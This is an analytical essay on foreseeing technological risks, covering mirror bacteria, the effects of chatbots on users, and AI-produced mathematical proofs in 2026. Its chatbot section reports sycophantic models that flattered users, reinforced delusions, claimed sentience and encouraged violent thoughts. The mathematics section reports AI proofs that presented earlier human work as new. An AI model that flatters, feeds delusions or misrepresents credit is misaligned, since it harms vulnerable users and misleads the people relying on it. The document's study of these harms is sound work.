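Many molecules come in two forms that, like left and right hands, have the same parts but are mirror images, so neither can be turned to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness, and Louis Pasteur first demonstrated it in 1848. Living things almost always use only one of the two forms. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. Nobody knows why life uses this arrangement and not its opposite.

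Molecules in the body work by fitting together, and a reversed molecule often fits as badly as a left hand in a right-handed glove. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose, but their bodies cannot use it for energy. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that this sugar was once patented as a calorie-free sweetener but cost too much to produce. Mirror molecules can make good drugs because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down. Etelcalcetide, which doctors give to some dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids.

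A mirror organism would have reversed versions of all these molecules. Evolution cannot turn ordinary life into mirror life, because it works in small steps and the change would require reversing every molecule at once. The warning is about mirror organisms because they could reproduce, unlike the mirror molecules that already exist.

### What mirror bacteria might do

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argues that mirror bacteria could therefore escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. Outside the body, viruses and other microbes that prey on bacteria help keep their numbers down, but many might be unable to attack mirror bacteria. The mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and keep infecting new hosts. In the worst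 case, they would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

Adamala and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out this worst case. No whole mirror organism exists to test, so the evidence covers only parts of the argument, such as experiments in which mirror proteins failed to trigger antibodies reliably. Michael Kay, a biochemist and one of the 38, says in a statement quoted by IFLScience that they don't have enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

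They are more confident that nobody could undo a release. Doctors might protect some patients with suitable antibiotics, and farmers might protect some crops, but no one could treat every forest and ocean. According to the technical report behind the warning, which Hanks quotes in the news site The Debrief, releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria might reduce their numbers but would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm.

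Unlike CFCs, mirror bacteria would reproduce, so a treaty signed after they had spread would achieve little. If the worst case is right, mirror life would be close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.

### How scientists changed their minds

Before 2024, scientists discussed mirror life mostly for its promise. Some wanted to know whether it was possible, and some hoped to use mirror bacteria to make mirror drugs. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists had talked informally about the risks for decades, but nobody assessed them thoroughly until building a mirror organism began to look possible.

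Mirror organisms may escape the defences of ordinary life because ordinary life can't recognise them. Most scientists who had considered the question had assumed that mirror organisms would be harmless because they would barely interact with other life. CFCs had likewise seemed safe because they reacted with almost nothing.

A proper assessment became more urgent as chemists learned to make larger mirror molecules and other researchers got better at assembling simple cells from non-living parts. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had worked towards mirror cells, told Scientific American that making one no longer depended on breakthroughs that might never happen.

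The group behind the warning included researchers who worked on synthetic cells and mirror molecules, along with immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease. Most doubted at first that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. After an analysis that filled a 299-page technical report, they concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They made no exception for organisms with safeguards designed to keep them from surviving outside a laboratory, because the safeguards could fail and someone else could use the same methods to build a version without them.

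These scientists were arguing against their own long-term goal, so it is hard to accuse them of exaggerating to advance their careers. They could still be wrong about the biology, and they invited others to look for mistakes.

Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away. Two of the 38 co-authors later wrote in Think Global Health that it could take 10 to 30 years, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives the same range and a cost of about half a billion dollars. At a British government roundtable in January 2025, participants showed some agreement that mirror organisms were at least decades away, but could not exclude a sudden breakthrough. Stuart Newman, a cell biologist quoted by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, expects them in about five years.

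### The response in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, scientists met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had drawn up rules for early genetic engineering fifty years before. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. *Science* reported that nobody at the meeting argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to slides posted by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Two authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

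More meetings followed. According to The Debrief, nearly a hundred people attended one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. The National Academies held a workshop that September at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that works with the scientists behind the warning. WHO published its explanation in February 2026. *Mirror Life*, a brief published in March by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposes a global forum to agree on limits. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and called for a worldwide moratorium, though none of these statements is binding.

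On 20 July 2026, the United States adopted the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. A footnote adds that this includes creating mirror organisms. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Infection Control Today (2026) reports that the policy is due to take effect in mid-November.

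The policy leaves large gaps. Stopping such research at organisations that take no federal money would require a new law, as the policy acknowledges. It also generally allows purely computational research, although the White House is to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. Eleven days after the policy appeared, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. That overlooks the American rule, although the rule is only a footnote about funding and falls far short of a plan.

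Outside the United States, funders have mostly made general commitments, and some signed the Asilomar statement. But in October 2026, writers from the National University of Singapore were still suggesting in The Straits Times that Singapore's funders could rule out such work. They also noted that no binding global ban existed.

### Is the risk overstated?

The British roundtable produced one of the more sceptical assessments, even though two of the 38 took part. Its notes, the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), point out that reversed molecules could hinder the bacterium as well as the immune system. A bacterium that the body cannot recognise might also be unable to invade the body's cells, and nobody knows which effect would matter more.

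Adamala and colleagues reply that mirror bacteria might not need special means of attack. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and healthy animals survive because their immune systems clear them. If the immune system did not respond, growth alone could kill. The roundtable accepted that even a little growth might do harm. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well mirror bacteria would grow inside a host, which nobody can measure directly without making some.

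Some speakers at the National Academies workshop thought that natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a mirror organism, and that it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. Waiting is reasonable with most uncertain dangers, because later rules can use better evidence. But Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a report from the research organisation RAND, argues that there would be few reliable early signs. Containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded.

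A ban on creating mirror organisms could prevent a catastrophe, and it would do almost no harm if the sceptics are right that such organisms are impossible. This makes a strong case for a narrow ban, but the roundtable warned that prohibiting all mirror research could end work on new drugs, materials and long-lasting data storage. Adamala and colleagues largely agree. They want no new restrictions on mirror-molecule research that is not aimed at making an organism, though they would prohibit a few components that would bring one much closer.

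It is harder to decide how early in the work towards a mirror organism restrictions should begin, because the same advances can lead to drugs or to mirror life. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor. The article in The Straits Times suggests increasing scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to an organism that can reproduce. This seems more workable than a single limit, but it requires regulators to notice when separate projects that look harmless could be combined.

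There is also some disagreement about what would be lost under a ban. The roundtable noted that chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror drugs in large amounts, and that mirror bacteria might be able to. WHO expects that better chemical methods could meet the need instead. AI that speeds up chemistry would strengthen WHO's position.

GMWatch also quotes critics who question the scientists' motives. The physician Dave Atkinson calls their statement "virtue signalling". Another critic says that worrying about something decades away lets scientists avoid arguments about risky virus research today. It is easier to give up research that is decades away than a project that already has funding. But the complaint is about what scientists say on other subjects, and it does not show that mirror bacteria would be safe.

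### A safety margin at ten times the speed

The safety margin is the time between a warning and the earliest date someone could build what it describes. The warning about CFCs came 46 years after their invention, so the margin was negative. Mirror life is estimated to be 10 to 30 years away, which gives a large positive margin, but that estimate depends on biology advancing at roughly its present pace.

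Suppose biological research becomes ten times faster at some point after the warning. The work still remaining would then take a tenth as long. If ten years of work remained in December 2024 and the speed-up began three years later, the remaining seven years of work would take about eight months. The table applies the same calculation to both ends of the estimate.

| When biology becomes ten times faster | Feasible by, if 10 years of work remained | Feasible by, if 30 years of work remained |
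|---|---|---|
| Never | December 2034 | December 2054 |
| December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2027 |
| December 2027 | August 2028 | August 2030 |
| December 2029 | June 2030 | June 2032 |

If the speed-up had begun with the warning, the shorter margin would have ended before WHO published its questions and answers and seven months before the American policy. Even the longer one would give governments only until the end of 2027 to reach a global agreement. If the speed-up began later, its starting date would matter more than whether mirror life had been 10 or 30 years away at the normal pace in 2024, because the 20-year gap between those estimates would shrink to two years.

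The British roundtable recommended that preparations be proportionate to the long timescale, which was sensible in January 2025 if progress was going to stay slow. A year later, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that sufficiently powerful AI could greatly shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. If that is plausible, a timescale of decades is a weak reason to prepare slowly.

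A full tenfold speed-up is an extreme assumption. If AI could not speed up half of the ten years of work, the margin would shrink to 5.5 years rather than one. AI also would not automatically remove the need for money and skilled staff. But related fields continue to progress. The Straits Times reports that in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations. The cell was neither mirror life nor fully alive, but it suggests that one of the technical barriers is getting lower.

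It also matters how soon mirror life becomes widely feasible after the first laboratory can create it. As long as a project costs half a billion dollars and requires rare expertise, a small number of governments and funders can stop it. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warns that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so more people could attempt it. At the old pace, governments might have years between the first laboratory able to create it and the hundredth. Faster progress could shorten that period too, and an agreement among the leading laboratories would soon cover only some of the people who needed to keep it.

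### Could AI have given an earlier warning?

The 2024 assessment relied largely on existing experiments and established biology. Immunologists knew how defences recognise bacteria, ecologists knew what keeps bacteria in check, and chemists knew that reversed molecules often fail to fit. But nobody had combined this knowledge in enough detail to assess the danger. AI that had read the literature in all three fields might have done so years earlier, and it could do the same kind of review for every ambitious goal in biology.

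People would still have to decide which of an AI system's warnings to believe. A system that checked thousands of research goals would probably raise many false alarms, and each serious warning would take time to examine. The warning about mirror life probably gained attention because scientists who had wanted to build mirror organisms had changed their minds. Governments might have paid less attention to the same argument from a machine.

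AI could not settle the remaining uncertainty just by reading existing research. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which does not require making a mirror organism. AI might help design those experiments, but animals and cells would still need time to respond.

Dangers would also have to be detected very early to make up for faster research. At ten times the present speed, a warning gives ten years' notice only if it comes when the technology is still a century away at today's pace. For a human forecaster, that is like identifying in 1925 a danger in the biology of 2025. AI might do better, but a warning so far ahead would necessarily be vague, and governments are unlikely to restrict research on that basis.

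### Why scientists could see this danger coming

Mirror bacteria would be reversed versions of familiar organisms, so biologists could describe them precisely before anyone made them and work out many of the likely effects from what they already knew. Nobody could have done the same for CFCs in 1928, because the chemistry that later revealed the harm was still unknown. Researchers had also said openly that they hoped to create mirror life, so there was a definite plan to examine.

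The possible harm from mirror bacteria also depends mainly on biology, and much less on how people would use them. To foresee the main danger, biologists had to ask what might eat the bacteria and what might kill them. These questions are difficult, but immunologists and ecologists routinely ask them about ordinary bacteria. Someone trying to foresee that cars would lead to retail parks, by contrast, would have had to predict the decisions of millions of drivers, shopkeepers and planners.

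The warning was also unusually easy to act on. The field was small, and scientists could give up mirror bacteria before anyone had built a business on them. Leaded petrol, by contrast, already had an industry behind it when health scientists objected.

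## Chatbots and companions: effects on users found after mass adoption

Hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots every week before anyone had good evidence of how this affected them, whereas biologists could warn about mirror bacteria before there was a product or an industry. Doctors have worried most about emotional dependence on chatbots and delusions that chatbots reinforce. Amodei includes both in his list of indirect effects. These harms arose through ordinary use by people who had chosen to talk to a chatbot and often enjoyed it.

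### From launch to a billion users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A year later it had about 100 million weekly users. By July 2025 it had 700 million, roughly a tenth of the world's population, and in 2026 it passed a billion.

The first reports of serious harm concerned companion apps, which let people talk to an invented character. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a character on the app Chai. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI, a similar service, and his mother sued the company that October.

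Most reports of delusions came in 2025. Some users became convinced that they had made a great discovery, or that the chatbot was conscious and had chosen them. The Human Line Project, a support group for such users, has documented almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Journalists call these delusions "AI psychosis", though doctors do not recognise it as a diagnosis.

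On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the new version as sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when what they said was harmful or delusional. Users noticed almost at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company concluded it should test models for personality problems as it would for any other safety risk.

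Removing the whole model proved much harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and strong protests led the company to quickly restore the old model for paying customers. Users protested again when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although the company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Late control was as difficult as Collingridge had expected, because the users' attachment to the model, which had worried doctors, also led them to oppose its removal.

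### How a chatbot might feed a delusion

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that delusions develop when a vulnerable person intensively uses a chatbot that tends to agree with them and make things up. Their account is provisional, but some evidence supports most of its steps.

Sycophancy starts in training, when AI companies adjust a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. People tend to like agreement. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's statement on the April update, says that the company uses signals such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

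In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of one AI model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults in Britain to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A company that judged the versions by people's first conversations would have overestimated how much more engaging users would find the warm ones after four weeks.

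A chatbot's agreement can mislead even a careful thinker. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* shows this with a formal model of a user who weighs evidence perfectly. In a simpler example, a woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she has made an important discovery in physics. She discusses it with a chatbot, which offers a point in favour in each reply. She assumes such a reply is twice as likely if the discovery is real, so each one doubles the odds. The odds start at 1 to 9, and after seven replies they are 128 to 9, or about 93 percent. Her arithmetic is right, but the chatbot would have encouraged her either way, so its replies were not evidence that the discovery was real. She could avoid the mistake by discounting its agreement, but only if she knew how strongly it tended to agree.

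Long conversations probably make this worse. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after hundreds of messages about a secret mission, it is likely to keep writing about the mission. OpenAI has said it is working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. A chatbot with memory might also carry a false belief from one conversation into the next, although the evidence for this is weaker. Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, and the memory made almost no difference to how attached they became or how they felt. But the participants were a cross-section of British adults, few of whom would have been developing a delusion.

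The last element is the user's own vulnerability. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot had supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but the doctors attributed his mania to drugs. If he had talked to a friend instead, that friend might have taken him to hospital sooner or might have sold him the drugs, so even a detailed case history cannot show how he would have fared without the chatbot.

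### What records and chat logs can show about delusions

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. The Star (2025) reports that in a given week about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent explicitly indicated suicidal intent, and another 0.15 percent showed signs of relying on the chatbot emotionally in place of other people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the last two groups would each be about 1.2 million people. City AM's *ChatGPT* puts the number showing signs of psychosis or mania at roughly 560,000 a week.

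The estimates measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300, more than four times the share of users who showed signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI would therefore expect to see many such conversations even if ChatGPT never made anyone ill. The company also designed the measurements itself, and outsiders cannot check them against the conversations.

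Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. For 28 of them, or 0.013 percent, clinicians' notes described chatbot use that made the patient's psychosis worse. The true number is probably higher, since a case appeared only if a clinician heard about the chatbot and wrote it down.

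Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 psychotic patients who used chatbots for harmless things like recipes. This suggests that people are most vulnerable early in the illness, though clinicians may also ask more about recent habits at a first episode. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before. The researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, while in 18 it seemed to have amplified existing symptoms.

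Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases (86 percent) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They say their study cannot show that the model was the cause, and growth in use could explain the pattern by itself. If ChatGPT averaged 100 million weekly users in the 17 months before the release and 500 million in the 23 months after it, 87 percent of use fell in the later period, about the same as the share of cases.

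Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study with similar results. Researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, most often by strengthening delusions. Chatbots may have helped some other patients, for instance to understand their symptoms. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, thinks doctors now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, but agrees that nobody has proved a causal link.

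*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21 percent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship.

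These logs confirm that chatbots sometimes behave as the proposed mechanism requires. They don't show that flattery is why these users were harmed, because Moore and colleagues had no logs from heavy users who stayed well, and sycophancy might be nearly as common in those. The 19 people were also far from typical, since many came from a support group and some had already appeared in the news.

Researchers cannot ethically give a flattering chatbot to people at risk of psychosis to test its effects. OpenAI could still get some evidence from its own records by checking whether signs of delusion became more common during the few days of the April 2025 update and then fell again. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to believe that chatbots worsen some delusions, but nobody can say how many, or how often they cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

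### Loneliness, comfort and dependence

Researchers can study loneliness with experiments, and some have found benefits from AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another, college students who used a companion designed for wellbeing felt better after six weeks than students without it. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. The trial compared them with people on a waiting list, so it shows that the chatbot was better than no treatment, and many people cannot get any treatment.

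A two-week trial with 296 first-year university students was less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that each student was assigned to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one journal sentence every day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved students' mood and expressed more empathy than the human partners. The researchers suspect that people also need to give support, which a chatbot does not require. They also say companions might do more for isolated people, such as some of the elderly, than for students surrounded by possible friends.

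Two longer trials looked for dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start.

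This finding doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot, but participants decided how long to talk, and people having a bad month might well have talked more. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but that doesn't prove the chatbots helped, because every participant had one and the improvement might have happened anyway.

Kirk and colleagues could test cause more directly in the British trial because they randomly assigned how warm each person's chatbot was. The warm versions made people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but did not measurably improve their emotional health or social lives. About 23 percent of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that can be an early sign of dependence. For every 23 people given a warm version,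 about one more showed this pattern than if they had been given a cold one. The sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

The clearest evidence of harm to ordinary users comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers blocked access to more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. A change of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The difference remained two weeks after participants regained access.

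Most of these people used ChatGPT to get things done, and only about 3 percent of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that when they went without it, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. If that explains the result, the loneliness is a second-order effect of the chatbot answering questions well, which left users no reason to ask anyone else.

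The effect is small and the evidence is thin. Participants knew they had lost access to their AI, so those who expected to feel better may have reported that they did. Their mood and broader wellbeing did not change, and nearly 30 percent did not complete the later follow-up. Even so, this is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned regular users to keep or lose access to their AI.

Two weeks is also short compared with a habit that may last for years. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using it intensively or for companionship had lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people. But they could have had less company for some other reason and turned to the app because of it. A summary on an app company's website, *do ai companions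 make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), reports that a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness and that loneliness predicted later chatbot use.

### Product changes, lawsuits and laws

A chatbot runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can change it for everyone in a day, which was not possible with refrigerators containing CFCs. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations showing acute distress to slower models that apply its safety rules more carefully, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI also planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way to name a trusted contact. The Star reports that experts found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in high-risk conversations. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users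 under 18.

These changes respond mainly to crises, which a company can recognise in the text of a conversation. The text doesn't show when a user has gradually stopped calling his friends, and his steady use looks like commercial success to the company.

Courts have so far decided little about whether chatbots caused these harms. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to minors, including the one brought by Setzer's mother. The settlements produced no ruling on whether the chatbots were responsible. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, and the company has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Moore and colleagues record seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to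 chatbot companies to demand safeguards.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. California requires companies to disclose that a companion is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal statements. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. An earlier draft would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over when a user threatened suicide.

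Laws like these might save lives in a crisis, but they would do little about the effect Zhao and colleagues found. A person who asks ChatGPT about a spreadsheet already knows it is a machine, and a ten-minute conversation is too short to require a reminder.

### Intervals measured in years and in users

The table gives the time from ChatGPT's launch to the main warnings, studies and laws. The numbers of users are approximate.

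| Date | Event | Time since launch | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Østergaard warns that chatbots could worsen delusions | 9 months | 100 million |
| March 2025 | MIT and OpenAI researchers publish their trial | 2 years 4 months | 500 million |
| November 2025 | New York's law takes effect | 2 years 11 months | 800 million |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | 3 years 1 month | 800 to 900 million |
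| July 2026 | China's rules take effect | 3 years 7 months | ChatGPT is not offered in China |
| November 2026 | Zhao and colleagues publish their experiment | 4 years | More than 1 billion |

Governments acted quickly by historical standards. New York's law took effect 27 months after Østergaard's warning, whereas the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the warning about CFCs. But the number of people using ChatGPT had grown about eightfold in those 27 months. An Italian regulator moved even faster because it already had powers under data protection law. In February 2023 it ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people.

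The laws also came before the best evidence. Legislators in New York and California responded to deaths and lawsuits, when no experiment had yet tested whether giving up AI made regular users less lonely. Waiting for one would have taken another year. They chose duties that cost companies little, which is a sensible way to act on weak evidence because a mistake is easy to correct.

Research has trouble keeping up with the products as well. Most of the cases that Bergson and colleagues found date from after GPT-4o's release, but OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT eight months before their study appeared in October 2026. Chatbots can help analyse data, as one did for Moore and colleagues, who could not have read and labelled nearly 400,000 messages by hand. But a study that follows people for a year still takes a year, and if companies replace their models every few months, it will always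 describe products that have since changed.

### ELIZA and the early warnings

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a description of his chatbot ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by turning keywords from the user's messages into questions. If a user mentioned his mother, it asked him to say more about her. ELIZA understood nothing, but users found it comforting and empathetic, as *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, but still asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

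In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that a short time with a program like ELIZA could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He meant the belief that the program understood them, not psychosis, so he foresaw attachment to chatbots much more clearly than the psychosis cases now reaching hospitals. Østergaard described such cases in 2023, before any had been verified. PsyPost reports that his examples included a person who thinks a foreign agency is spying on him through the chatbot and another who believes he has devised a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's launch, researchers at Anthropic had already reported flattery in large language models, which tended to repeat users' opinions back to them.

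Dependence and delusion were therefore known risks, but nobody knew how common they would be. Experience with ELIZA could not have shown this, because only a few people could use it at a time and it could not hold a long conversation. A warning without verified cases gave companies little reason to delay a popular product.

The loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found among people who mostly use AI for work is closer to a surprise, but it too has a precedent. Robert Kraut, who co-wrote that study, reported in 1998 that people who used the internet more became slightly lonelier and less involved with their families. When he and his colleagues followed up with many of the same people about three years later, most of the harm had faded.

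## Mathematics in 2026: proofs arriving faster than people can absorb them

In 2026 mathematics came closer to compressed progress than any other science, so mathematicians had a great deal of AI output to read. MacAskill and Moorhouse had expected mathematics to be among the fields that sped up most, but people still read, judge and teach new proofs at their old pace. Because mathematicians were reading the output themselves, they could describe what AI was doing to their field within days, while doctors needed years of patient records and experiments to learn how chatbots affect their users.

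### From the Leiden Declaration to Astra's ten results

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions that the mathematician who runs a website on these problems had missed.

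Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model produced a real result. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that a square grid was close to the best arrangement, but the model found better ones. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and they wrote a companion paper to explain it.

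By then 16 researchers were finishing the Leiden Declaration, which they had begun after a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. They published it on 2 June 2026. AFP's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that more than 150 professors backed it, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. According to The Indian Express's *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, the signatories complain that AI models fail to cite the human work they use and produce wrong arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs. They also object that companies announce results in press releases without enough detail for anyone to check them. They expect students and early-career mathematicians to suffer most.

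On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results that it had obtained with an early version of its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computing needed to find all ten would cost about $2,000. One result concerned how tightly balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Another showed that some groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry, are not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them closely.

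OpenAI said at first that nobody had made progress on the main questions for at least ten years. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two mathematicians disagreed. Steven Miller said the proof about balls depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that the manuscript presented it as new. He thought this pointed to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio found that the result about groups combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. He believed OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the manuscript, and he blamed the company's publicity for ignoring the earlier progress. OpenAI then corrected its announcement. The correction confirms that the first version was wrong, but not that anyone left out the credit on purpose.

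### The Navier-Stokes proof

On 8 September OpenAI announced a much bigger result, about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how water, air and other fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose a question about these equations as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids can't, because they consist of molecules. The answer therefore has no immediate practical use, but it shows mathematicians whether the equations themselves can break down.

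In its main form the equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu = f

where u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity or internal friction, and f is an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. It is easy to write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and then calculate the force that would cause it, but that force will usually become infinite too. The prize problem requires a force that stays smooth. The terms on the left must therefore grow without limit and still cancel each other almost perfectly.

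Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to attack the problem by combining infinitely many layers of smooth flow into one flow that breaks down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the layers added up to a force that was not smooth enough for the prize, and that the remaining task was to make the force smooth enough.

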